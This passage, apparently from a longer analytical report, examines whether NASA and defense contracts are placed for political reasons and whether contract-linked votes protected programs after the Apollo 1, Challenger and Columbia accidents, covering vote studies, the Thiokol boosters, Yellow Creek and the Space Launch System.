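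Contracting in Missouri and New York also suggests that NASA was not placing work to keep legislators loyal. New York had one of the two largest delegations in the House, which would have been a good reason to find the state new work when Grumman finished the lunar landers, but NASA let its spending there fall. NASA may have tried to replace the work and Grumman may have lost the later competitions on merit, but in that case merit was deciding where the work went.

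Geography limited the choice of some sites for technical reasons. The lower stages of the Saturn rocket were too wide for roads or railroads, so NASA needed factories and test stands that barges could reach. It built stages at an existing government plant in New Orleans, which raised Louisiana's contracts from $79,000 in fiscal 1961 to $185 million two years later, and tested them in a Mississippi bayou. Many places on the Gulf Coast and the big rivers also had barge access, so politics could have decided among them without making the engineering worse.

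The contracting rules also left room for officials to favor particular states. In the early 1960s, NASA spent about 90 percent of its procurement money through negotiated contracts, which officials awarded by comparing the quality of proposals and the competence of companies. Only 10 percent went through sealed bidding, where the lowest bidder won. When two proposals were close, officials could have let a company's location decide, and the records would look no different.

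Subcontracts are a separate question because prime contractors usually pick their own suppliers. Park and colleagues found that a company is less likely to subcontract to another firm the farther away it is. This is consistent with companies wanting suppliers they can visit, and hard to reconcile with a general policy of reaching as many districts as possible. Federal rules also require prime contractors to set aside part of the work for small and disadvantaged businesses, which pushes companies to use more suppliers whether or not they care about Congress.

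But averages over 1.4 million subcontracts would not reveal a company that placed a few dozen orders for political reasons. Someone at a prime contractor who wanted a subcontractor in one more state could get one for the price of the Wichita order.

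## What roll-call studies find about contracts and votes

Adding a subcontractor in another state protects a program only if some legislators vote differently because of it. Early roll-call studies mostly found weak links between contracts and votes. Later studies found stronger links in places that depend heavily on military money and in votes on some NASA budget bills.

### How a vote study works

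A typical study takes one or more recorded votes and builds a table with a row for each member. One column gives the vote, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and others give contract money per resident, the member's party, and local conditions such as unemployment. Many studies add an ideology score calculated from the member's other votes. A regression then estimates how strongly each of these factors is associated with the vote when the others stay the same. In effect, this compares the votes of members who differ in contract money but are alike on the other factors.

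Because a vote can only be yes or no, researchers usually use logit or probit regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes. They often report a marginal effect, which is the change in that probability from one more unit of a variable, such as one more dollar of contracts per resident. If that effect is 0.003, a member whose state gets $50 more per resident than a colleague's is about 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

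A correlation between a district's contracts and its representative's votes does not show that the money changed the votes. A town with a shipyard may also be home to many retired sailors, who would favor a bigger navy even if the yard closed. Studies usually address this by controlling for party and ideology, but doing so can remove too much. Thorpe points out that in the 1950s, Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did. By the 1980s, Republicans supported it more, after decades in which defense contracts flowed disproportionately to the South and West, regions that had begun to vote Republican. If the contracts helped make Republicans the pro-military party, controlling for party discards part of the contracts' effect. Leaving party out creates the opposite problem, because votes produced by party loyalty are then attributed to the contracts.

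Comparing the same members' votes when only one thing changes gives better evidence. Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, cite an example from earlier research on the space station. Twelve Republicans who had voted for the station under President George H. W. Bush voted against it under President Clinton, and thirteen Democrats switched the other way. Station contracts in those members' districts probably changed much less than the politics of supporting the president. For these 25 members, at least, party seems to have mattered more than local contract work.

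### Hawks, and members who protect one shipyard

Robert Leggett, a California Democrat, was among the members of the House Armed Services Committee most eager to cut military spending, but he lobbied hard for a naval shipyard and an air base at home. He said that if 8,000 people in his district were working on a submarine, he was not about to end the contract. Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, took it as almost certain that a member in that position would vote for the submarine, and asked whether those jobs would also make the member support military spending in general.

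Theories of a military-industrial complex predicted that members of Congress whose states or districts depended on military spending would be more hawkish. Ray explains that earlier tests gave this idea little support. Senators from states with an unusually large military economy were slightly more likely to be hawks, but the correlations were small, and party and ideology may have mattered more. Tests in the House also found little evidence of a link.

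Those results are weak evidence against the idea that contracts protect programs, because they measure general hawkishness, which was Ray's question. A study that scored Leggett on twenty defense votes would have counted him as a dove with a big shipyard in his district, and so as evidence against the theory. Yet he would have voted reliably for the one program that employed his constituents, and a program in trouble after an accident needs that kind of vote.

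### Who receives the contracts

Contracts and votes could also match because powerful legislators steer work to their own districts. *The Great Arsenal of Democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf 2001) summarizes five studies of this question, including Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991). Few of them found that committee seats or seniority had much effect on where military contracts went. In *The Independent Review*, Reilley cites other work by Mayer and a 1999 study by Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist as research that recognizes the influence of political incentives on defense spending. The two summaries are compatible, because politics can affect how much the military buys, or which weapons, without sending the orders to committee members' districts.

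During the Second World War, the government had to place an enormous amount of new work quickly. Donald Nelson, who helped choose sites for defense plants in 1941, recalled "platoons of Senators and Representatives" arriving to plead for their towns. But studies of spending by state found that existing industrial capacity best explained which states received the military's purchases. Politics, especially party loyalty, helped explain where the government put new plants and bases. The difference makes sense because an order for engines has to go to a company that can make them, while officials can build a new facility in many places. Rhode and colleagues caution that a national emergency may be a poor guide to normal times.

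If most contracts go where the factories already are, rewards for friendly legislators are probably not the main reason that contracts and votes are correlated. But the correlation still may not show that contracts influence votes, because voters near a factory or base, such as retired sailors, may be hawkish for other reasons.

### Public opinion and the Reagan buildup

In 1981 Congress approved the first budget of President Reagan's military buildup. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, examined whether House members were following their voters. He used the House votes on the defense appropriation bill for fiscal 1982, on the compromise with the Senate, and on an amendment to cut weapons purchases and research by 2 percent, which failed 202 to 197. From these votes and the characteristics of members and their districts, he estimated the total Pentagon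 budget each member wanted.

Bartels measured public opinion with a 1980 election survey in 108 districts, which asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from greatly decreasing defense spending to greatly increasing it. Iranian militants were holding American hostages at the time, the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and in 107 of the 108 districts the average respondent wanted an increase. The survey had only about 19 usable answers per district, so Bartels had to correct for sampling error.

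Bartels estimated that each point on the scale raised a representative's preferred budget by $12.9 billion. The national average was 1.235 points above neutral, which implies an increase of almost $16 billion. The actual increase after inflation was $16.3 billion, though Bartels acknowledged that such a close match must be partly a coincidence. He also found that representatives with safe seats responded to opinion about as strongly as those who had barely won, so fear of losing the next election cannot be the whole explanation.

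Bartels also measured Defense Department spending per resident of each state, which includes military pay as well as contracts. An extra $1,000 per resident raised a member's preferred budget by $7.7 billion, although with so few members the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.5 billion to $15 billion.

By his coefficients, a member equally likely to vote either way would become about 63 percent likely to cast a pro-Pentagon vote if the member's state received $259 more per resident, which is one standard deviation. Being a Republican instead of a Democrat would raise the chance from 50 percent to about 74 percent, and having constituents one standard deviation more hawkish would raise it from 50 percent to about 84 percent. Local money was therefore the weakest of the three influences, but it could still have decided the vote on the amendment to trim weapons spending, which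 failed by only five votes.

Pentagon spending also affected votes through public opinion, because people in states with more of it were more hawkish. Including this indirect effect raised Bartels's estimate of the effect of $1,000 per resident from $7.7 billion to between $10 and $12 billion. Public opinion still better explains the size of the 1981 increase, since opinion had shifted sharply in a year or two and the location of military work had not. The location of the work helps explain which members most wanted to spend more.

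Bartels repeated the analysis on 25 other defense votes from 1981, some of them about particular weapons or construction projects. In 22 of them, members' votes were strongly related to their constituents' views on defense spending in general. This fits poorly with the contract theory, which implies that votes on a weapon should depend on who builds it.

Public enthusiasm had faded by the end of 1981, but Pentagon budgets kept growing for several years. Bartels suggests that the first Reagan budget may have created momentum for later spending by starting or expanding big purchases, such as the MX missile and the B-1 bomber. This is close to Spinney's account of front loading.

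### Local reliance

Rebecca Thorpe blames the weak results of earlier studies partly on their neglect of local reliance. She also argues in *The American Warfare State* that those studies lacked good information on private contractors and relied too much on military bases, airfields and naval yards. She compiled her own data on where the leading defense companies had facilities, and expected reliance on these facilities to be greatest where few people live.

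Thorpe's dependent variable is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with a member's support for the military. It is based on 34 House votes from 1993 to 1997, listed in Appendix 5.2. Sixteen concerned disputed weapons and related research, twelve concerned general defense spending, and six concerned arms sales and similar policies. The average score was 0.62 across 1,305 cases, one for each district in each of three Congresses (Appendix 5.1). Republicans averaged 0.88 and Democrats 0.41. The explanatory variables include the number of defense facilities in the district, its population density, and a combination of the two. She also recorded the local military population, seats on defense committees, campaign money from the defense industry, party and ideology.

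She told UW Today that the members of Congress who most consistently support military spending and war come disproportionately from districts that rely unusually heavily on defense money. In her view, these members gain politically from the spending whatever is happening abroad.

For 2005 and 2006, Thorpe lists the 83 most dependent districts in *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts*. Republicans held 54 of them. Alaska is first, with two people per square mile and 13 defense facilities. The list also includes an urban Virginia district near the Pentagon, with about 19,000 people per square mile and 47 facilities.

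Those 83 districts are about a fifth of the House, so their members would need 135 allies for a majority. Most other members have much less at stake. *Appendix 6.1. Descriptive statistics* lists an average of $151 million in prime contracts per district but a median of zero. Each district in the top tenth received at least $336 million, and the largest total was $17.6 billion. A regression on the whole House can easily miss an effect that is strong in a few dozen districts and absent in the rest.

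Thorpe's argument persuasively explains why the average effect is small, but her vote data are an imperfect test of it. Republicans already scored so close to the maximum that contracts could hardly have raised their scores, so most of the room for a local effect was among Democrats. The score also averages many votes, which makes members like Leggett hard to identify, because a Democrat who fought for a missile built at home and opposed everything else would get a low score.

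The density measure is also crude. Its scale runs from 0 to about 196,600, and each district's value appears to be the gap between its density and that of the most crowded district, in people per square mile. Wyoming, with about 18 people per square mile, and the Omaha district, with about 4,900, are less than 3 percent of the scale apart. If the variable entered the regressions in this form, it mostly separated the centers of the largest cities from everywhere else and captured little of the difference between a remote factory town and a suburb.

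A district's reliance on contracts may also be partly a result of political support. In her dissertation, *The Welfare-Warfare State*, Thorpe (2009) found that economic and political factors steer military spending toward rural areas with less diverse economies. If representatives of dependent districts win more contracts, the districts become more dependent, so data from a single point in time cannot show whether the reliance or the political support came first.

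Even so, military programs were hard to cut in those years. The House rejected all eleven amendments on the list that would have cut general defense spending. In 1993 it also voted against ending purchases of the D-5, a submarine-launched missile, even though the Soviet Union had collapsed.

House votes on the B-2 bomber were closer, with members keeping money for additional aircraft by 219 to 203 in 1995 and by 216 to 209 in 1997. Northrop's 1989 map showed B-2 work in all but 52 districts. If that map had still been accurate in 1997, at least 157 of the 209 members who voted against more bombers would have represented districts with a supplier. The real number was probably lower, because by then the states had redrawn their districts and some suppliers must have finished their work. But many members clearly did not think a local B-2 supplier was reason enough to vote for the aircraft.

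### Five votes on space

Researchers have few roll-call votes on NASA to study. Machay and Steinberg list space bills from 1989 to 2017, and the Senate held no recorded votes on them. The House held ten, five of which were nearly unanimous. Machay and Steinberg studied the other five, which were on three authorization acts and two bills about private spaceflight.

They tried two measures of local interest. The first was the share of a state's transportation equipment workers who made spacecraft and their parts, with a similar measure for aircraft. The second, which worked better, was NASA's contractor spending per state resident in the year before the vote. Both versions controlled for party, age, sex, technical education, state income, unemployment, and whether a NASA center was in or near the district. The table gives the results for contract money.

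| House vote | Result | Effect of $1 more NASA contract money per resident | Effect of being a Democrat | Votes the model predicted correctly | Correct if everyone is predicted to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA authorization for 1992 | 361–36 | +0.1 points, not significant | –7 points | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| NASA authorization for 2000 | 259–168 | +0.3 points | –69 points | 86.6% | 60.7% |
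| Commercial launch, 2004 | 269–120 | none | –62 points | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| NASA authorization, 2010 | 304–118 | +0.3 points | +9 points | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Commercial launch, 2015 | 284–133 | none | –75 points | 88.7% | 68.1% |

Contract money predicted support for the 2000 and 2010 acts, and chance alone would produce so strong a link less than 1 percent of the time. It did not predict votes on the two commercial bills, which had little to do with NASA's budget. Machay and Steinberg conclude that legislators vote according to local contract money when money is at stake, and otherwise according to party or general pride in NASA.

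In 2010 the average member's state received about $37 of NASA contract money per resident. At 0.3 percentage points per dollar, going from no contract money to that average adds about 11 points to the probability of a yes vote. The effect varies with the member's initial probability, because in the logit model the same increase multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 1.9. That would raise a 50 percent chance of voting yes to 65 percent, and an 80 percent chance to 88 percent.

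Party mattered far more in the 2000 vote. Offsetting the 69-point effect of being a Democrat would have taken about $230 per resident, and no state received more than $181. Party had much less influence on the 2010 vote, which concerned the future of human spaceflight after the shuttle and split both parties.

The model's estimates imply that NASA's contracts decided the 2010 vote, but the model predicts votes too poorly to support that conclusion. An average effect of 11 percentage points across the 422 members who voted amounts to about 47 votes. The bill needed two-thirds, or 282 votes, and received 304. However, guessing that every member voted yes is right 72.0 percent of the time, and the model is right 72.5 percent of the time, a difference of about two members. Contract money may well have raised the odds of support even so.

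Machay and Steinberg suggest that NASA could gain support by spreading its activities across more of the country, but their results are only limited evidence that this would work. If the effect is linear, $1 billion in contracts adds about four votes wherever it is spent, because a larger state has more representatives but receives less money per resident. Spreading the money would therefore help only if it reached members who were still undecided instead of members who would have voted yes anyway.

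The model includes party but no score for ideology, so a general liking for government spending could look like a response to contracts. The contract figures are also for whole states. All 53 of California's representatives in 2010 had the same number, whether or not their districts had a rocket factory, and the 422 votes contain at most 50 different values of the contract variable. Unless the statistics allow for that, the result looks more certain than it is. Machay and Steinberg note that the jobs may not be in the state, since a company can do the work elsewhere. Park and colleagues found the same problem in defense contracts. An authorization act provides no money, so a vote for one is only an indirect test of support for spending.

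In the model that leaves out contract money, members with a NASA center somewhere in their state were about 21 percentage points more likely to vote yes in 2000 and 19 points more likely in 2010. A center in the member's own district had no clear effect on any of the votes, but few members have one, so the estimates are very imprecise. In 2010, members from districts next to a center were 32 points less likely to vote yes. Machay and Steinberg call this an "envy effect", but the estimate is only borderline significant and depends on a small group of members.

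In 2000, the link between space jobs and votes was also the opposite of what one would expect. Members from states with more spacecraft workers were less likely to support the bill. Some may have voted no to protest that it did too little for the industry, since they knew it would pass anyway. Machay and Steinberg think the more likely reason is that the bill had become a partisan fight.

### Decisions that leave no vote to study

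Jarvis (2001), in *The Phantom Menace*, argues that floor votes are a poor place to look for local influence. Votes are public and opponents can use them in the next campaign, so he expected members to vote by party and ideology. He expected more varied motives, including campaign contributions, to show up in less visible acts such as cosponsoring a bill. He studied missile defense in the 1990s, when most of the money went to a few large firms, so he recorded local interest as yes or no. He counted a district as yes if it received more than $100 million or lay close enough to a plant that its residents might work there. Party and ideology were so closely correlated in his data that he could not easily separate their effects.

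Jarvis also describes the private wish lists that members give the House Armed Services Committee. The lists sort requests into district, state and national interests, so members tell their colleagues which projects they want for local reasons. The committee can protect a program by granting such a request without a recorded vote, and a roll-call study will miss that protection.

More seriously for the question of disasters, none of the votes in these studies was about whether to end a program because it had killed people. Bartels studied the size of the Pentagon budget in 1981. Thorpe's list has votes on bombers, fighters, submarines and missiles, but none on the V-22 Osprey. Machay and Steinberg analyzed space votes on budgets, policy and the rules for private companies.

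The closest case is the commercial launch bill of November 2004, which the House passed 21 months after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its seven crew members. Members disagreed mainly about how much the government should protect the passengers and crews of private spacecraft. NASA contracts had no measurable effect on the vote, while party had a very large effect. But the bill put hardly any NASA money at risk, so the vote cannot show how members would have voted on the shuttle itself. Machay and Steinberg list no recorded vote on the NASA authorization act of 2005, the first after the accident, or on the 2006 resolution that congratulated the agency on returning the shuttle to flight.

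## Apollo and the space shuttle after their fatal accidents

The vote studies don't test the third link, so evidence on it has to come from what presidents, committees and contractors did after particular accidents. NASA has lost three spacecraft crews, in 1967, 1986 and 2003. Each time the president wanted to keep flying, so it is hard to credit contractors with saving the programs. But the budgets, hearings and lobbying after each accident show what legislators with program work in their states or districts tried to protect, and how often they succeeded.

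### Apollo after the fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule on its launch pad in Florida. Lambright describes Apollo's supporters as a coalition that NASA's administrator, James Webb, had built and now had to hold together. The most important supporter, President Lyndon Johnson, let NASA investigate itself, and Congress delayed its own inquiry until NASA's board had reported in April. The board blamed both the agency and North American, the California company that built the capsule, for careless work.

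The hearings that followed went badly for Webb. Legislators had learned of a 1965 internal report that sharply criticized North American, and Webb was evasive about it. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the Senate space committee and had long been at odds with Webb, looked for evidence to force him out. Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, the most influential Republican on the committee, supported Webb.

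Local contracts don't explain which side each senator took. Maine and New Mexico were among the 42 states that together received only 16 percent of NASA's prime contract money in the 1960s, an average of less than 0.4 percent each. New Mexico probably had more to lose, since NASA tested Apollo's spacecraft engines at White Sands, but its senator was the one pressing NASA.

Large contracts did not stop members of Congress from criticizing NASA either. New York was one of the largest recipients, but its representative John Wydler accused Webb of "an obsession with secrecy", according to Time's *Back to the Job*. Members also asked whether a former Johnson aide had helped North American win the capsule contract. Under Smith's questioning, Webb admitted that NASA's evaluation board had preferred Martin in 1961. He and three assistants had overruled the board because North American had more experience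 in space and its cost estimates were 30 to 40 percent lower.

No one found proof of corruption, and the inquiry faded that summer. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the Senate committee recommended that NASA go on to the Moon within the planned time, provided that safety came before the schedule. Webb made North American replace its senior space manager and put Boeing in charge of overseeing how the capsule and rocket fitted together. North American lost some of its work, but the program continued.

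Representative Don Fuqua, a Florida Democrat, thought the Apollo 1 fire had done the most damage among members of Congress who had been neither strong supporters nor critics of NASA, according to American Spacecraft's *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969*. A wide spread of small contracts is supposed to win over such members, so if Fuqua was right, the small contracts protected Apollo only weakly.

The budget is a better test than the hearings. NASA requested $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968, and Congress cut $517 million, about a tenth. Apollo made up half of the request but took less than a tenth of the cut. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that it lost $50.5 million out of $2,546.5 million, or 2 percent. Space science lost 22 percent. Congress also eliminated Voyager, a planetary program largely unrelated to the probes of the same name launched in 1977.

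The cuts also fell heavily on Apollo Applications, a plan to use Apollo rockets and capsules for other missions after the Moon landing. NASA asked for $454 million, and Congress appropriated $300 million. Webb then moved some of that elsewhere, leaving $253 million. Between May and October 1967, the number of planned launches fell from 40 to 24. Johnson did not oppose the reduction.

Apollo and Apollo Applications relied on many of the same factories. Legislators who mainly wanted to protect jobs had at least as much reason to defend Apollo Applications as Apollo, because work on the landing program was going to run out. Congress funded the landing and let Apollo Applications shrink. That is easier to explain if Congress wanted to keep its promise, or avoid wasting money already spent, than if it wanted to protect suppliers.

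Support for Apollo had looked weaker before the fatal fire. On 24 June 1964 the Senate voted on an amendment by J. William Fulbright of Arkansas to cut Apollo by a tenth, or $267.75 million. Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414* lists the result as 38 to 42, so three senators changing sides would have passed it. NASA had placed its main Apollo contracts by the end of 1961, but they had not produced a comfortable majority. A failed amendment is not directly comparable with a final budget, but Apollo was clearly no easier to cut in 1967 than in 1964. By then NASA had flown the Gemini missions successfully, had spent billions more, and was much closer to the Moon.

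The war in Vietnam hurt NASA's other plans more than the fire did. The war cost about $2 billion a month in Johnson's last two years, so NASA's $517 million cut would have paid for about eight days of it. When Johnson signed NASA's authorization in August 1967, he warned that the federal deficit might reach $29 billion instead of the $8.1 billion forecast, and said the country had to "distinguish between the necessary and the desirable".

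The protection ended once astronauts had landed on the Moon. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, although it already had rockets for them. Its share of federal spending fell from 4.4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent within a decade, and Lambright puts its buying power in the 1970s at a third of the peak. The United States had won the race, voters had other concerns, and Apollo's huge network of contractors could not sustain its funding.

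### A replacement for *Challenger*

The loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 left NASA with three shuttle orbiters, and officials had to decide whether to build a fourth.

The White House was considering a replacement for Challenger before the accident investigation was over. The CIA's *SIG(Space) Meeting, 18 April 1986* (1986) records a meeting of senior officials on the consequences of the accident. The president's science office had already told the group that the country needed a replacement orbiter. The meeting opened with the news that a Titan 34D, an uncrewed Air Force rocket, had blown up that day. With both the shuttle and the Titan in trouble, the government had few other ways to launch its heaviest satellites.

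Rockwell, which built the orbiters, was cautious in public. That same month one of its executives, identified as Beall in the Los Angeles Times (1986), said "I think we will need another orbiter", and the newspaper noted that no Rockwell official had taken a public position before. The company may have said something different to legislators in private.

In June Lagomarsino (1986), a California Republican, wrote to President Reagan to urge his continued support for a fourth orbiter. He also wanted NASA to dedicate an orbiter to Vandenberg Air Force Base, which was in his district. The letter supported both requests by pointing to the Soviet space program. Legislators defending a local base have good reason to cite a foreign rival, so their use of that argument is weak evidence of their motives.

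On 15 August 1986, President Reagan approved a fourth shuttle orbiter. In *Statement on the Building of a Fourth Shuttle Orbiter* (1986), he argued that without it NASA would have to postpone or cancel long-term projects.

Palmdale, where Rockwell had built the earlier orbiters, and Lompoc, the town beside Vandenberg, then competed for construction of the new orbiter in what the Los Angeles Times' *Palmdale Beats Out Lompoc for Shuttle Pact* describes as a "lobbying war." NASA chose Palmdale for the $2.1 billion project after Rockwell estimated that Vandenberg would cost nearly $150 million more and take five months longer. Lagomarsino got the part of his request that the White House already favored, but his district did not get the construction, and no shuttle ever flew from Vandenberg.

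### Thiokol keeps the boosters

Most of the contract politics after the Challenger accident concerned the boosters. Thiokol, which became Morton Thiokol in the 1980s, had made every shuttle booster motor at its Utah plant since winning the contract in 1973. GAO's *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986) recounts NASA's attempts to bring in a second manufacturer. A 1974 plan lapsed when the shuttle fell behind schedule, and a 1978 plan lapsed for lack of money. NASA announced a third plan on 21 January 1986, a week before the accident, then suspended it until investigators could establish the cause.

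The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* reported that four of Thiokol's competitors, Hercules, Aerojet, United Technologies and Atlantic Research, were lobbying NASA to pay for testing and certifying a rival motor. Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House science committee, said the country "cannot remain captive to one solid rocket supplier". Hercules was building a $140 million plant 90 miles from Thiokol's, so Utah's legislators had constituents on both sides of the competition.

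Congress leaned toward Thiokol's competitors. In June 1986 House and Senate negotiators told NASA to study other designs, including a one-piece motor casing, and to seek a second manufacturer if it could afford one. NASA nevertheless had Thiokol redesign the failed joint. Agency officials told GAO that this was the quickest way to return to safe flight and would use the most existing hardware. A new manufacturer would have needed between $52 million and $101 million just to qualify its motor, according to the companies' estimates.

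GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) found that the estimated cost of Thiokol's contract had more than doubled, from $594.1 million to $1,367 million. About $505 million of the new total was for redesign and recovery work, on which Thiokol earned no profit. The company also gave up $10 million of profit on earlier work, on the condition that NASA would not formally find it responsible for the accident. The most profit it could earn still rose slightly, from $84.4 million to $86 million.

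A company can therefore keep its work after a disaster without a majority in Congress to defend it. The legislators most active on the boosters wanted to take work away from Thiokol, but the company kept it because NASA had no other certified supplier and didn't want to wait for one. GAO thought this dependence might have weakened Thiokol's incentive to find and fix quality and safety problems before the accident. In 1989 NASA was planning to buy another 142 motors from the company, without competition, for $2.3 billion.

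### Whether politics put the joint in the booster

Critics have made the more serious charge that political favoritism toward Thiokol, a Utah company, led to the shuttle's fatal weakness. James Fletcher, who ran NASA when it chose Thiokol in 1973, had been president of the University of Utah. Motors made in Utah had to travel to Florida by rail, and they were too large to ship whole. Each went in four segments, with three joints for workers to close at the launch site, and one such joint failed.

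The claim about transport is sound, because a Utah factory could not have delivered a one-piece motor. Fletcher's ties to Utah are a reason for suspicion, but they are not evidence that those ties decided the award. Thiokol beat Aerojet, Lockheed and United Technologies for the contract, and NASA said it chose Thiokol for its lower cost.

A factory on a river would probably still have built the boosters in segments. United Technologies was already making segmented boosters for the Titan in California. After the Challenger accident, NASA planned a new shuttle motor for a site on the Tennessee River, which barges could reach, and that motor still had three segments, one fewer than the Utah motor. The Utah location may therefore have added one joint to each booster. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed the design of the joint, which was too sensitive to temperature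 and other conditions. The redesigned Utah motor had as many segments as the original, and it had flown on 26 missions by October 1992 without a significant safety problem.

### Yellow Creek

The clearest contest over local work after the accident concerned a new advanced booster motor. Congress required NASA to open the motor's development to competition, partly to end Thiokol's monopoly, and told the agency to consider a government-owned plant so that later contracts could go to a different operator. GAO's *Follow-up Evaluation of NASA's Solid Rocket Motor Procurement* (1989) judged the first competition full and open, but warned that government ownership of a plant does not guarantee later competition.

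NASA chose Yellow Creek in northeastern Mississippi, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had abandoned a half-built nuclear plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Government-Owned, Private Facility Options* gives the expected number of jobs as 2,000. The site was in the district of Jamie Whitten, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee. Mississippi's two senators, Thad Cochran and Trent Lott, welcomed the award to a team led by Lockheed. The Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Picked to Build New Space Shuttle Rocket Boosters* lists companies from Ohio, Texas and Illinois on the team. The Illinois company was Morton Thiokol, which stood to lose its monopoly but now had a share in the replacement.

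The case for the motor soon weakened. It was supposed to make the shuttle safer and let it carry about 12,000 pounds more. By 1992 the existing motor was working well, and the two heavy cargoes that had justified the extra power might not need it. GAO's *Status of Advanced Solid Rocket Motor Program* (1992) found that the estimated development cost had risen from $1.67 billion to $3.25 billion in four and a half years, and that the first flight had slipped from 1994 to late 1998. Two advisory groups questioned whether NASA should build the motor.

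President George H. W. Bush proposed ending the project in his fiscal 1993 budget, but Congress refused and provided $360 million. The contractor argument predicts that Congress would restore money for a doubtful project in a powerful chairman's district. But the administration had not fought very hard, since its budget message offered to reconsider if Congress gave NASA a larger total budget.

In February 1993 Scott Klug, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced a bill to end the Advanced Solid Rocket Motor. It had 75 cosponsors, split almost evenly between the parties, according to ProPublica's *ASRM Termination Act*. In June the House left the motor out of its version of NASA's spending bill, but in September the Senate voted 53 to 47 to keep it. The League of Conservation Voters counted the Senate vote on its environmental scorecard because the fuel was dirty (*Advanced Solid Rocket Motor*,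 1993).

Negotiators from the two chambers then tried a compromise, described in the American Institute of Physics' *Conference Report Language on NASA* (1993). The motor would get $124.9 million, less than half the request, and construction at Yellow Creek would get another $32.6 million. If NASA decided against the motor, it could use the $124.9 million only to close the project down and move other booster work, including making nozzles, to Mississippi, so the plant would survive without the motor.

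The House rejected the package on 6 October by 305 votes to 123 because the procedural rule for the debate allowed no separate vote on the motor. The League of Conservation Voters credits the revolt to Klug and to James Hansen of Utah. Thiokol's plant was in Utah, and the compromise could have moved some of its work to Mississippi. Hansen, the motor's most committed opponent, was therefore probably protecting work in his own state.

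Two weeks later House members got their separate vote and chose, 401 to 30, to end the motor. The Los Angeles Times' *House Vote Against Shuttle Engine Plan May Kill Project* (1993) reported that the project had already used about $1 billion and would cost $4 billion in total. G. V. Montgomery, a Mississippi Democrat, asked NASA to find a use for "a $1-billion building in Mississippi that certainly needs to be used". GAO (1993) had reported that summer that closing the existing contracts would cost $212 million, far less than the remaining $3 billion.

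Several things had changed in a year. Whitten was no longer chairman, the deficit had become a leading issue, and NASA might launch the space station without the motor. It's impossible to say which mattered most, but the procedure clearly mattered too. The motor did well while negotiators and committee leaders could fold it into a bill that paid for many other things, and support for it collapsed when every member had to vote on it by name.

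The jobs did not last. Aviation Week's *NASA shuts down Yellow Creek plant in cost-cutting move* reported that Thiokol made nozzles at Yellow Creek with about 90 workers until NASA ordered the plant to close. The University of Mississippi's *NASA in Mississippi* puts the total spent on the site at $1.5 billion.

### *Columbia* and a date for the end

Foam from the fuel tank damaged *Columbia*'s wing at launch, and the orbiter broke up over Texas on its return in February 2003. This time the accident led to the end of the vehicle. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would finish building the International Space Station and then retire, which he expected by 2010. The accident investigators had advised NASA to recertify the whole vehicle if it wanted to fly the shuttle beyond 2010.

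The shuttle had large workforces in Florida, Texas, Alabama, Louisiana and Utah. Its planned retirement in 2010 was a test of whether legislators from those states could keep a dangerous vehicle flying, and Congress largely accepted the date. However, a 2008 authorization act ordered one extra flight to carry a physics experiment to the station, and for several months barred NASA from any step that would make flights after 2010 impossible. The last shuttle landed in July 2011, about a year late, and thousands of contractor jobs near the launch site disappeared.

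A 2005 proposal to stop flying the shuttle immediately also found little support. Here again the contracts are only one explanation. The station was half built, and no other vehicle could carry the laboratories that Europe and Japan had waiting for launch. The shuttle stayed in service for about as long as it had work that only it could do. Of the 22 flights after the accident, 21 went to the station and the other repaired the Hubble telescope.

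Legislators insisted more on keeping the shuttle's workforce than on keeping the shuttle. In the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, they directed the agency to use the shuttle's people, factories and equipment as fully as possible in developing its successors. Constellation, the Moon program Bush had started, was already doing so, and its first rocket was to lift off on a lengthened version of the shuttle booster made in Utah. Until at least 2010, a member of Congress from a shuttle district could therefore accept the shuttle's retirement and still tell voters that the local plant had a future.

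### From the shuttle to the Space Launch System

When President Obama proposed ending Constellation in February 2010, NASA had already spent about $9 billion on it, and the shuttle's contractors stood to lose both programs.

A December 2009 spending law barred NASA from ending any part of Constellation, or starting a replacement, without further approval from Congress. When Congress failed to pass the next year's spending bills on time, its stopgap laws extended the ban until April 2011. As a result, NASA had to keep paying for parts of a program that the president and Congress had by then agreed to replace.

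The NASA Authorization Act of October 2010 was a compromise. It accepted Obama's plan to hire private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and in return it ordered NASA to build the Space Launch System, under existing contracts where practicable. The act also specified how much the rocket must lift, a detail usually left to engineers. Utah's legislators presented the bill as protection for their state's rocket industry. Machay and Steinberg found that House members from states with more NASA contract money were more likely to vote for it.

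The resulting rocket kept many of the shuttle's suppliers. The former Thiokol plant in Utah makes its boosters, which have five segments instead of the shuttle's four. The rocket's early flights use engines left over from the shuttle. Boeing builds the central stage in New Orleans, in the government plant that made the shuttle's fuel tanks and, before that, a stage of Apollo's rocket. Lockheed Martin kept its work on Orion, the Constellation capsule.

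Congress protected even a part of Constellation that no longer had a purpose. NASA was building a tower in Mississippi to test an engine for one of the cancelled rockets. Congress ordered the agency to finish it, at a total cost of about $350 million, and then maintain it for $700,000 a year, according to ABC News' *$350M+ Spent on NASA Tower Project That Never Took Off* (2014). Roger Wicker, a Mississippi senator, had sponsored the requirement, which passed as one provision of the 2010 act. The House ended Yellow Creek, a comparable Mississippi project with a similarly weak justification, in a separate vote.

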